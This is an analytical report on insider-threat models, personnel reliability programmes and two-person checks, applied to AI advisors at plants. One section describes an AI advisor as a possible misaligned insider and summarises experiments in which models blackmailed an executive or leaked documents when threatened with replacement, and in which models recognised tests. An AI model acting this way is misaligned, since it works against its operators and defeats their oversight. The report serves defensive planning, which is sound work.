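Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, tried to explain why insiders attack. They worked at CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University that had studied 49 cases of sabotage with the US Secret Service. Their model uses the 30 of those cases that had enough detail.

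In the model, an employee gets used to some freedom or reward, such as unrestricted use of the company's computers, and expects more of it the longer managers allow it. Then the employee loses it, perhaps because a new supervisor enforces the rules, becomes disgruntled and starts to behave badly at work. Managers respond with sanctions, which restrain some people and make others angrier. Meanwhile the employee prepares an attack, often by creating secret accounts that make the preparations harder to discover.

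All 30 insiders had unmet expectations, and 97% had worried their supervisors or colleagues before the attack. In the larger set of 49, 92% attacked after something bad had happened at work, and 59% had already left the organisation.

These percentages describe only people who attacked, so they don't show how many employees with the same grievances did nothing. The researchers chose the best-documented cases, which may have favoured insiders whom managers had already noticed. Moore and colleagues warn that such findings can't be generalised with any confidence, and that their proposed countermeasures rest on expert opinion.

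Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* describes a similar sequence that also covers espionage and workplace violence. It starts with a personal predisposition, such as a psychiatric disorder or a history of breaking rules, followed by stress, behaviour that worries other people, and a poor response from the organisation. Risk grows as these factors accumulate, roughly in that order. Shaw and Sellers add that very few employees show all of them, that good management can divert someone from this path, and that the science of predicting insider attacks is still at an early stage. Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* also includes "crime scripts", the patterns of action that accompany insider attacks.

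The Maroochy case fits both accounts. The supervisor left after a strained relationship with the contractor, the council turned down his job application, and the faults began within weeks. But the warning signs were spread across two organisations. The contractor saw an unhappy engineer leave, and the council made a routine hiring decision. The Doel case can't be used to test either account, because the culprit's identity and history are unknown.

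### The trust trap

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan warn managers against assuming that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere, that colleagues will read warning signs correctly, that staff follow the security rules or that a single barrier is enough. They also warn against worrying only about malicious acts, since careless staff can do serious harm or make it easier for others to cause it. They drew these lessons from failures, so the guide is better evidence of how security breaks down than of how often it does.

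At Maroochy, staff at first blamed the trouble on installation errors, which was natural because the system was new. The equivalent with AI is to blame bad advice on hallucination, and that explanation will nearly always be correct.

The CERT model includes a feedback loop called the trust trap, which helps to explain how organisations become complacent. Managers who trust their staff monitor them less and therefore discover fewer warning signs. The risk then looks smaller, so they trust the staff more and monitor them even less.

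This part of the model applies to AI almost unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the insider's motives. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer to one question in 50. If staff check half the answers and catch every error in them, they find one error per 100 questions. If they relax and check only a tenth, they find one per 500. The assistant now appears five times as reliable, although it hasn't changed. A plant can avoid this mistake by dividing the number of errors found by the number of answers checked, which gives one in 50 both times. This works only if staff choose which answers to check at random.

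### The AI as the insider

An AI advisor that many employees consult every day can learn which sensors are unreliable, which inspections are late and which supervisor asks questions. A human insider might need years to learn as much. If the advisor were misaligned or compromised, it could use this knowledge to choose when to act, as the IAEA expects insiders to do. It would resemble the type of insider the IAEA calls active and non-violent, who works by stealth or deceit.

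Most stages of the critical path don't apply to an AI advisor. A model doesn't go through a divorce or fall into debt, and it doesn't arrive late or quarrel with colleagues. In the CERT cases, such behaviour gave managers their best chance to notice that something was wrong. A model could also switch from good advice to bad within a single conversation, with no visible build-up.

It is also doubtful that deterrence would work on an AI advisor. The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to give up if identification becomes likely, and it recommends telling staff about sanctions. A plant can switch a model off, but nobody knows whether the threat of being switched off would change a misaligned model's behavior, or in which direction.

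In some ways, though, an AI is easier to investigate than a person. The plant can record every answer it gives. Engineers can ask it the same question a hundred times, changing one detail each time, to see which changes affect the answer. They can also test a copy without the original detecting it, though a model may still recognise a test from the way it is written.

Copies also change how the risk is spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 plants has a 1% chance each year of employing someone who deliberately gives colleagues bad advice. On average, one plant a year has such an employee. If the plants are independent, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The chance that ten or more do is then below one in ten million.

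Now suppose that all 100 plants use the same advisor, and that it has a 1% chance each year of developing a flaw that produces the same bad advice everywhere. The average is still one affected plant a year, but in 99 years out of 100 there is no trouble, and in the other year every plant has it at once. Insider threat programmes protect one organisation at a time and offer little guidance on failures that affect many at once. In practice the flaw would not affect every plant equally, because their staff ask different questions. The first plant to find a shared flaw can also warn the other 99, which is an advantage.

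### The engineer as the unwitting insider

The models can also be applied to the engineer who passes on the bad advice, but the classification depends on why the advice was bad. The IAEA counts someone as an unwitting insider only if an adversary is exploiting them. If an outsider has tampered with the advisor, the engineer fits this definition well. If the advisor is mistaken, there is no adversary, and the engineer is closer to CISA's accidental insider. If the advisor is misaligned, it is exploiting the engineer, but it isn't an adversary in the IAEA's sense, because the guide uses that word only for individuals.

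The engineer might also count as negligent. If the plant required someone to inspect a pump before dismissing its alarm, and the engineer knew this but skipped the inspection, CISA's description of negligence would fit the engineer regardless of what was wrong with the advisor.

An investigator who treats the engineer as negligent will probably recommend discipline. One who sees an accident might ask why the plant's approved software gave a confident wrong answer with no temperature reading beside it. Calling the engineer negligent could also discourage other engineers from admitting that an assistant had misled them, and the plant would lose its best source of information about bad advice. Shaw and Sellers found that clumsy responses by employers sometimes increased the danger from malicious insiders, and clumsy responses to honest insiders would probably do a different kind of harm.

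The usual training for unwitting insiders may not help much either. It teaches staff to distrust things like links in unexpected emails, but the company has told them to use the AI advisor. The engineer in the pump example did nothing a course on phishing would forbid. The personal warning signs in the CERT model are no more useful, since the engineer isn't angry with anyone. Stress still matters, but only because a tired engineer is less likely to walk to the pump.

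### Tests of AI models as insiders

Official guidance has so far concentrated on people who use AI against an organisation. CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) describes a wider section, which also warns that insiders with privileged access could poison a model's training data or alter its parameters. Such an insider could compromise a previously sound AI advisor.

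SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the guide does not cover the risk from AI systems themselves. The article quotes security executives who want the guide to cover it, including one who counts AI agents as insiders alongside contractors and vendors. Their companies sell products for this problem, but the argument is reasonable for agents that hold passwords and can change things. Their main remedy, restricting what each agent may do, has less effect on an advisor that can only read and answer.

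Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment on the question, tested 16 language models from several developers. Each model handled email for a fictional company and had a harmless business goal. In some versions the model learned that the company was about to replace it, and in others that the company's plans now conflicted with its goal. Models from every developer sometimes acted against the company, for instance by blackmailing an executive or leaking confidential documents, and some did so in most runs of a scenario. The models did this less often when told not to, but they did not stop entirely.

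The scenarios were artificial. The researchers put compromising information where the model would find it and left it few acceptable ways to protect its goal. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models could also send emails on their own initiative, whereas an advisor mostly answers the person who asked. The experiment is good evidence that some models of the time would harm their employer under contrived pressure. It is much weaker evidence about whether a maintenance assistant would quietly mislead an engineer, which would take a plausible technical falsehood rather than a threat.

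The threat of replacement closely resembles the dismissals in the CERT cases. This may be because the researchers wrote the threat into the scenario, or because the training data is full of stories about people in that situation. If AIs imitate such stories, theories of human motive could predict their behaviour better than their lack of debts and grievances would suggest. But there would still be no weeks of bad behaviour beforehand to serve as a warning.

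Anthropic has reported much lower rates of this behaviour in later models. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model often recognised when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more in some tests. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. These results are only a rough guide to the newer models that plants are buying in late 2026.

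### A faulty instrument or an untrusted supplier

Perhaps an AI advisor isn't much like an insider. Plants already depend on gauges that drift and on products from companies they don't control, and their routines for handling both don't depend on assumptions about anyone's loyalty.

An engineer who thinks of the advisor as an instrument will measure its error rate on questions with known answers, compare it with independent readings and take it out of service when it fails. This is the right approach for a mistaken advisor, which is probably the source of most bad advice. But a gauge can be wrong in only a limited number of ways, so a test at a few points is good evidence of its accuracy between them, whereas a language model can answer 99 questions about pumps correctly and invent a sensor fault in reply to the next. Calibration also works only if the instrument behaves the same way when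 nobody is testing it, which may not be true of a misaligned or compromised model.

Treating the advisor as a supplier's product shifts the focus to the company behind it. The plant can ask to be told before the model changes, repeat its acceptance tests after each update, and require the supplier to report faults found at other sites. Of the three views, only this one deals directly with identical copies. The insider guides partly overlap with it, since the IAEA treats vendors with access as potential insiders, and CISA's third-party threats include flaws in systems as well as hostile people.

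Maroochy shows how much a supplier contract can matter. Abrams and Weiss judged the contract inadequate on security and on controls over the contractor's own staff. The contractor also had a strong interest in solving the problem. According to Idaho National Laboratory, it spent more than A\$500,000 on doing so, while the council spent A\$176,000. An AI company with thousands of customers may care less about one waterworks. A supplier may also be honest and careful but unaware of what is wrong with its model.

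| View of the advisor | Suits best | Main controls | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty instrument | Mistaken advisor | Calibration, independent readings, removal from service | Errors that avoid the tests |
| Untrusted supplier | Compromised advisor, shared flaws | Contract terms, acceptance tests, notice of changes and faults | Flaws the supplier doesn't know about |
| Insider | Misaligned advisor, targeted tampering | Limits on knowledge, protected logs, unpredictable checks | Ordinary errors that fit no suspicious pattern |

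Most of these controls can be used together, but they conflict on two questions. The first is how much the advisor should know. Giving it all the plant's records should make it more accurate, because an advisor that can see a pump's vibration data is less likely to misread the pump's temperature. But the IAEA recommends dividing up sensitive information so that no insider can collect enough of it to plan an attack. A sensible compromise might be to give the advisor full records for the equipment under discussion, but no details of who checks its answers or when.

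They also conflict over what a good record is worth. A plant can reasonably calibrate a gauge less often once it has proved stable. An insider with a spotless record may simply be waiting, so the checks have to continue, at times the insider can't predict. If staff check a random fraction $c$ of the answers and recognise every bad one they check, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ bad answers is

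$$1-(1-c)^k$$

If staff check one answer in ten at random, they have about an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 bad answers, but only a 10% chance of catching a single bad answer. Random checks are therefore much less useful against an advisor that misleads staff once than against one that does it repeatedly. Someone has to check every answer that could wreck a turbine if it were wrong, however good the advisor's record is.

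## What can personnel reliability programmes catch?

Personnel reliability programmes mainly catch drug and alcohol use, illness, and conduct that worries other people. They offer little direct protection against bad advice from an AI, because an operator who believes a false explanation can pass every check. Some of their methods could still help plants control the AI itself, especially disguised tests and the power to remove it from service before investigating.

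### Entering, staying in and leaving a programme

The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons or the most sensitive nuclear material, and people who guard or transport either. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004), as it stood in July 2026, managers can also nominate other positions. They must first look for tighter physical or administrative controls that would make certification unnecessary, and use them if feasible.

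A candidate needs a high-level security clearance and must complete training and agree in writing to medical examinations and drug tests. The supervisor then reports what they know about the candidate's conduct, and a doctor and a psychologist assess the candidate's health. A management official weighs these findings together with drug and alcohol test results, and a security specialist reviews the candidate's security file. The certifying official then decides whether to certify the candidate, and must resolve any doubt against the candidate.

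Certification lasts at most 12 months, and staff go through all four reviews again each year. They also face random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, with two hours' notice. Between reviews, they must report their own medical conditions and any worrying behaviour by certified colleagues. Anyone who takes five consecutive days of sick leave must see medical staff before returning to normal duties.

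A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must immediately stop their work and access, and tell a management official within 24 hours. The removal is a precaution, not a finding that the person is unfit, so it doesn't by itself justify cutting their pay. The official investigates and reinstates the person or refers the case to the site manager, who can revoke the certification. The person then has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing, they must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify reinstating them.

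### Lighter checks at nuclear plants and on the grid

Commercial nuclear plants divide personnel reliability between two sets of rules. One, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, applies to anyone who can enter protected areas without an escort and anyone who could harm the plant's safety by electronic means, even remotely. The plant checks their identity, employment, credit and criminal record, asks for references from outside the family and gives them a psychological test. Once they have access, a supervisor reviews them every year, and they must report worrying behaviour by colleagues. The plant rechecks criminal and credit records every five years, or every three for reactor operators, armed guards and some network administrators.

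The other set of rules, called fitness for duty, covers drugs, alcohol and fatigue. The number of random tests plants currently carry out each year equals half the number of people in the programme. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed cutting the rate to 25% for most of the plants' own employees, who test positive much less often than contractors. The rate would stay at 50% for licensed operators, security staff and supervisors of safety-related work. The proposal was apparently still not final on 28 October, when Hale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the same executive order.

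The electric grid has much lighter checks. NERC's standard *CIP-004-7* covers people with access to the computer systems that run the North American transmission grid. It requires an identity check and a seven-year criminal records check, according to a training company's summary, Coggno's *NERC CIP Cybersecurity Training for Electric Utilities and Grid Operators*. Another vendor's summary, The Art of Service's *NERC CIP NERCCIP-2*, adds that companies must repeat the assessment every seven years and revoke access within 24 hours of a termination.

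| | Energy Department programme | Nuclear plants | Electric grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks at entry | Security clearance, medical and psychological assessment, drug and alcohol tests | Employment, credit and criminal records, references, psychological test, drug and alcohol tests | Identity, criminal record |
| Later checks | All reviews yearly, random tests at least yearly | Supervisor's review yearly, random tests, records every three or five years | Criminal record every seven years |
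| Colleagues must report concerns | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned in either summary |

None of these rules applies to a waterworks, so the engineer in the pump example may have faced only whatever checks the employer chose to make.

### What the audits and drug tests measure

Most published performance figures are about drugs. US federal regulations (eCFR) require nuclear plants to record test results and attempts to cheat, and to analyse the data every year. PNNL, a US national laboratory, used such data to build performance measures for the regulator, including rates of random testing and of violations. *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* (Chirayath, 2024) found that people test positive at about the same rate at nuclear plants as in transport jobs, and that random tests catch substantially more contractors than permanent staff.

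These results show that the tests find drug users, though not how many they miss. According to the NRC, attempts to cheat the test make up 25% to 30% of drug-test violations each year, mostly by people who hand in a specimen that isn't theirs. The figures don't include people who cheat successfully. Drug-test results also can't show whether a programme would find a saboteur.

The Energy Department does not appear to publish how many people it removes from its programme. *Allegations of Mismanagement of the Human Reliability Program* (2017), by the department's Office of Inspector General, found that nobody involved in the guard force's programme at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, kept a complete list of removals. Two employees continued sensitive duties for up to six days after an official had decided to remove them, because the signed letter was slow to reach the contractor that sent out the notices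 restricting access. Only three of the 503 drug tests the guards took over two years followed suspicious behaviour. The guards may have given little cause for suspicion, or their supervisors may have missed the signs.

Cases could also be slow to resolve. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Procurement Administration and Human Reliability Program Revocations* (2016) found that some agents who transport nuclear weapons spent years on paid leave awaiting a decision. Since a 2018 revision, the department's rule has required written notice within five business days of a temporary removal, but it still sets no deadline for deciding whether to reinstate the person.

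A more recent audit, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Implementation and Administration of the Human Reliability Program* (2024), examined the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. The full report is secret, but its public recommendations are to search for gaps in access controls and to check exception logs monthly.

All three audits are mostly about administration. A programme could keep perfect lists and deliver every letter on time while removing the wrong people.

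### The cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. Some had shared answers by text message, and others had known but not reported it. By the end of the month the Air Force had implicated 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews. It discovered the cheating by chance, during an investigation into illegal drugs.

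These officers worked under the military's Personnel Reliability Program, which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) describes as a way to ensure the safety and security of the nuclear deterrent. The month after the scandal broke, an Air Force colonel explained in *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014) that the officials who certify staff are normally their commanders, who assess them constantly. At Malmstrom, commanders were also part of the problem. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed they needed perfect scores to win promotion, and investigators blamed leaders for encouraging this belief.

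The case is much better evidence of the limits of observation by colleagues than of incompetence, since most launch officers passed when the Air Force retested them. Cheating was so common that an officer who did it would not have seemed unusual, and reporting it meant accusing half of one's colleagues. If most engineers at a plant accept an assistant's answers without checking, the engineer who accepts its answer about the pump alarm won't stand out either.

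### Why nobody knows how much sabotage the programmes prevent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has 100,000 certified staff and that without a programme one of them would commit sabotage every ten years on average. The programme stops 80% of saboteurs, and each year it also removes 1% of everyone else. Over ten years it removes about 10,000 people who would never have sabotaged anything and, on average, 0.8 of a saboteur, or about one saboteur in every 12,500 removals.

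Nobody could tell from the files which of the people removed would have committed sabotage. If a supervisor removes someone for heavy drinking, no one finds out what they would have done had they stayed, so a removal that prevented sabotage may look like a routine case. The other removals are not necessarily mistakes, because it is worth keeping a drunk operator away from a reactor even if the operator is not a saboteur.

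Counting acts of sabotage is a weak test of whether a programme works. If acts occur independently at a constant rate, averaging one per decade when the programme does nothing, the chance of a decade without any is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. A programme that stops 80% of them raises that chance to $e^{-0.2}$, or about 82%. A decade without sabotage is therefore only 2.2 times as likely with that programme as with one that does nothing. Raising the ratio to 20 would take about 37 years without sabotage, and by then the programme would probably be very different.

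A plant has the same difficulty with an AI advisor that might betray it once in ten years. Ordinary mistakes are easier to study because there are enough of them to count.

### A healthy, loyal operator with a false belief

The Energy Department's rule lists 13 kinds of behaviour and circumstances that should concern a supervisor, including drug use, debt, deceit, hostility and unusual stress. Someone being blackmailed might well show one of them. But a person who has accepted a false explanation has no reason to be secretive or upset, and the engineer in the pump example was probably satisfied with the night's work.

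The Code of Federal Regulations defines reliability as "an individual's ability to adhere to security and safety rules and regulations". An engineer who consults the approved assistant and completes the right form meets that definition, unless the plant also required an inspection and the engineer skipped it.

Colleagues might still notice a change in working habits. An engineer who used to walk to the equipment may start closing tickets from a desk, or quoting the assistant when someone asks for a temperature. A supervisor could compare how many alarms each engineer dismisses with how many inspections the engineer made before dismissing them. People can notice these signs without knowing whether the assistant's advice was right.

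Reliability programmes are a poor place to report minor lapses. At a nuclear plant, a concern about a colleague goes to an official who reassesses that colleague's access and must withdraw it if there is reason to doubt their trustworthiness. Few people would start that process over an unread gauge. A report to the maintenance supervisor is more likely to get somebody to inspect the pump, and it doesn't put anyone's career at risk.

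The programmes do give some indirect protection. Limits on working hours reduce fatigue. Background checks cover some of the people who could tamper with an AI advisor, because the nuclear access rule puts certain network administrators in its stricter group. But that group is for staff who look after important plant systems, so it may not include whoever maintains an assistant on the business network, and it is even less likely to include the supplier's programmers.

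### Putting the model through the process

A plant could vet the AI advisor as well as the people who use it, by testing the model before deployment instead of running a background check. In some ways testing is more powerful, because a model can answer thousands of questions about invented faults in an afternoon. But a 40-year-old applicant has perhaps 20 years of work that former employers can describe, while a new model has almost none, so nearly everything depends on the tests. Nuclear plants don't accept character references from an applicant's close family, and for the same reason they would be wise not to rely only on the developer's own test results.

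The Energy Department's requirement to look for other controls first is also worth copying. If a plant bars an assistant from commenting on whether alarms are genuine, and staff respect the restriction, the assistant's mistakes are less dangerous.

Logs and repeat tests would replace continuing observation. The way the nuclear industry checks its drug-testing laboratories is a good model. Each quarter, plants send a laboratory at least ten blind samples, which look like real specimens but have correct results the plants already know. The NRC reports that this reveals unsatisfactory work every year, including drug-positive samples that came back negative. A plant could likewise mix questions with known answers into the assistant's ordinary work.

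Ten questions a quarter would not be enough, because an assistant that gives a wrong answer one time in 50 would get all ten right in 82% of quarters. Asking 150 questions raises the chance of catching at least one error to about 95%, and each question costs much less than a urine test.

Withdrawing a model should be easier than removing a person, since software has no salary to lose and no right to a hearing. That also makes it easy to justify resolving every doubt against an assistant, a policy that is harsh on an employee. But every user loses a suspended assistant on the same day, while another guard can cover a suspended guard's shift. Managers may therefore hesitate to suspend an assistant, particularly if staff have forgotten how to find things without it. Regular days without the assistant would make it easier to switch off. After a suspension, someone would also have to review the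 open work orders that the assistant had influenced.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Vetting a person is useful only if the same person turns up the next day. Nuclear plants check fingerprints, and anyone who spends more than 30 days outside an access programme loses their authorisation. But a supplier can replace the model behind an AI assistant overnight without changing the product's name, and the plant's test results then apply to a model the plant no longer uses. Running the model on the plant's own computers prevents this if staff record exactly which version they tested. Even then, new instructions or documents can change the same model's answers.

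Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. People similarly try to cheat drug tests by bringing synthetic urine. The NRC's answer is to let plants use saliva tests more widely, because a collector can watch the whole procedure. A drug laboratory also knows which chemicals to look for, whereas bad intentions in a model have no equivalent marker. Test questions disguised as real ones help if the model can't tell the difference. They help less if an outsider has altered an AI advisor to lie about a single pump, because it could answer every question about other equipment honestly.

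One AI model can work for many employers at once. A person with a denial on record at one US nuclear plant can't enter the protected areas of another, even under escort, without repeating the full initial access process. Plants share records to enforce this, but the rule applies only to people. A supervisor can see most of what an employee does, whereas staff at each plant can see only that plant's conversations with a shared assistant.

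The NRC describes a similar concentration in drug testing, where so few laboratories serve the industry that a fault at one usually affects many plants. Plants could turn their reliance on the same model into an advantage by pooling the results of disguised questions. If 100 plants use the same version of a model and each asks it ten different questions a quarter, together they get 1,000 answers. An error that affects one answer in 500 would then appear at least once in about 86% of quarters. The plants would have to keep the questions out of the supplier's training data, or the next version might have learned the answers.

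## Do two people protect a decision when both consult the same AI?

A second person adds much less protection when both people get their information from the same AI, because a wrong answer may well lead them to the same mistake even if they never discuss it. The second person remains a strong safeguard if they look at different evidence, form a view before reading the AI's answer, and can object without getting into trouble.

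### Which checks are for slips and which are for sabotage

"Double-check" can mean at least four things. The least formal is peer-checking. A US Department of Energy handbook, quoted in *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), describes it as two people working together before and during an action to keep the one performing it from making a mistake. For example, the colleague might notice that the operator's hand is on the wrong valve.

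Concurrent verification is stricter. In the Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), the operator and the verifier each identify the component for themselves and agree on the action, and then the verifier watches the operator carry it out. This suits jobs where checking afterwards would be too late, such as fitting a temporary wire that could shut down critical equipment if put in the wrong place.

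In independent verification, the verifier stays away while the operator works, then later reads the procedure, checks the label and looks at the valve. The guide recommends separating the two people by time and distance because someone who has watched an operator go through the same steps will naturally assume that the operator got them right.

Peer-checking and both kinds of verification guard against slips. They assume that anyone can make a mistake, but that two people are unlikely to make the same one independently.

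The two-person rule is also a defence against sabotage. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people at almost any operation with a nuclear weapon, and both must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. The Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) treats the rule as a form of tamper control. It counts a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, even if they touched nothing. Both people must be certified under the personnel reliability programme, and they must stop a wrong act as well as report it. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* gives the rule's purpose as preventing both accidental and unauthorised actions.

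The two-person rule works against sabotage because a saboteur in the pair has to recruit, distract or fool the other person. Whoever drained the turbine oil at Doel would have found it much harder with a colleague watching. A misaligned or compromised AI is outside the pair, and its advice can make a harmful action look correct to both people, so they can carry it out even if they are loyal, certified and attentive.

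Independent verification has a different gap, because the verifier compares the equipment with criteria that normally come from a procedure or checklist. If bad advice from an AI has already got into the procedure, the verifier will approve a wrong valve position because it matches the procedure. In the pump example, nobody moved a component, so there was nothing to verify.

### The arithmetic of dependence

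Engineers have a standard way to estimate how much a second person helps. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Let $N$ be the probability that either person errs when nothing connects them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that the five equations all have the same form:

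$$P(\text{second errs}\mid\text{first errs}) = d+(1-d)N$$

The weight $d$ is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. Multiplying the result by $N$ gives the probability that both people err.

| Dependence | Chance that the second errs after the first | Both err if $N=0.01$ | Both err if $N=0.48$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $N$ | 0.0001 | 0.23 |
| Low | $(1+19N)/20$ | 0.0006 | 0.24 |
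| Moderate | $(1+6N)/7$ | 0.0015 | 0.27 |
| High | $(1+N)/2$ | 0.00505 | 0.36 |
| Complete | $1$ | 0.01 | 0.48 |

For a practised task, $N$ might be 0.01. With zero dependence, both people get it wrong once in 10,000 times, so the second person makes errors 100 times rarer. With high dependence, both get it wrong about once in 200 times, which is 50 times as often, and the second person only halves the error rate.

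In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 0.48 was the share of students without feedback who gave up a right answer to a chatbot that was always wrong. Because these students were laypeople, the figure is only an illustration and not an error rate for operators. Dependence between two people's errors makes less proportional difference at this level than at lower error rates, because even two fully independent people would both be wrong 23% of the time. When a false explanation is that persuasive, giving each person better evidence helps a plant more than adding a third or fourth person.

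The weights are close to guesses. According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical basis for them, and the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. But analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years.

Yang and Park estimated $d$ from data on students who started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of about 14%. These estimates are rough. One of the 100% values comes from a single student out of 16, who failed both actions in the pair. In all eight pairs, at least one student failed both actions, which favours high values. The same student also performed both actions, so the results show how one person's errors follow each other, which may differ from how errors pass between two people.

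### One wrong answer and two readers

THERP leaves the analyst to choose a level of dependence by judgement, but for a shared AI the analyst can calculate it. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that an assistant answers one question in 50 wrongly. Anyone who reads a wrong answer accepts it with probability 0.48, and nobody makes other mistakes. Two engineers ask the assistant the same question from different buildings and never speak to each other.

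Each engineer errs with probability $0.02\times0.48=0.0096$, or about once in 100 questions. If their errors were independent, both would err about once in 11,000 questions. But whenever one of them has erred, the assistant must have been wrong, so the other errs with probability 0.48. The chance that both err is therefore

$$0.02\times0.48^2\approx0.0046$$

or about once in 217 questions. In THERP's terms, $d$ is about 0.47, which is nearly high dependence between two people who have had no contact.

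The Department of Energy's usual way to make two people independent is to separate them by time and distance. This stops one person's actions from influencing the other, but it doesn't help when both engineers have read the same answer from the AI. Talking to each other could make them more or less dependent. One might persuade the other, or they might discover that neither has looked at the pump.

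### Two students at one screen

Skitka and the psychologist Kathleen Mosier tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. They used the same simulated flights as Skitka's study of individuals. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 crews of two. In each crew, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and also did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other work. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

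The students had one of three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and another learned that they must. The last group also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of all students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did no better than individuals on either measure, and the "Verify" prompt made no difference. Only the training about the errors helped, though it had no effect on missed events. Students who had it followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could.

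The experiment's size is unlikely to fully explain why it found no difference between individuals and crews. If one person misses 1.85 events out of six on average, two people watching independently should both miss only about 0.6. With 48 individuals and 48 crews, a gap that large would probably have been visible. The second watcher was evidently far from independent, because both students looked at the same small screen with the same aid on it, and one of them was doing sums. Colleagues in a control room have different panels, different duties and much more training, so they should do better.

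*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. This is compatible with Skitka's result, in which even the best-trained group followed more than two wrong instructions out of six. A plant that explains these errors to its staff can expect some benefit. Adding "please verify" to every answer from an assistant is easier, but this evidence suggests it has no effect.

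### Double-checks on hospital wards

Medicine has the best data on how double-checks work in practice, because many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before giving it. Westbrook, Li, Raban and their colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

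The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked only 36 of these (1%) independently. For 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse had shared information that could influence the other, such as the expected dose. Doses that got the required double-check were not significantly less likely to involve an error than those that didn't (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

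An engineer primes a colleague in the same way by forwarding the assistant's explanation with a request to confirm that a sensor is faulty, though the form will still show two signatures.

The study included only 36 independent checks, far too few to count as evidence against them. It also found that where double-checking was optional, the doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses who ask for a check because they have doubts may pay more attention to the answer. But the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general, and an observational study can't separate these explanations.

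Other studies are just as mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two nurses do better than one. Only three were of good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. The most encouraging result is from *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass et al., 2018), in which 43 pairs of nurses handled a simulated emergency with planted errors. Those assigned to double-check found more of the errors than those assigned to single-check.

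Nurses also skip checks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found reasons including interruptions, lack of time, no second nurse nearby and a belief that the check was unnecessary. They cite earlier research in which nurses deliberately skipped the check when the risk seemed low or they felt sure of their own and their colleagues' accuracy. An AI assistant that is usually right could easily produce the same confidence.

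### Habit and groupthink in nuclear crews

Nuclear plants rely heavily on human checks, but Watson and Sides found no published evidence of how effective those checks are. They are consultants who reviewed the checks at a British nuclear site and now offer a method for improving them, so they have some interest in finding problems. Still, their account closely resembles the hospital research. Checks at the site had become habitual. Some staff relied on others to catch errors, and people checking a more senior colleague's work might not raise concerns. Superficial two-person checks had also lowered operators' opinion of the more demanding independent ones.

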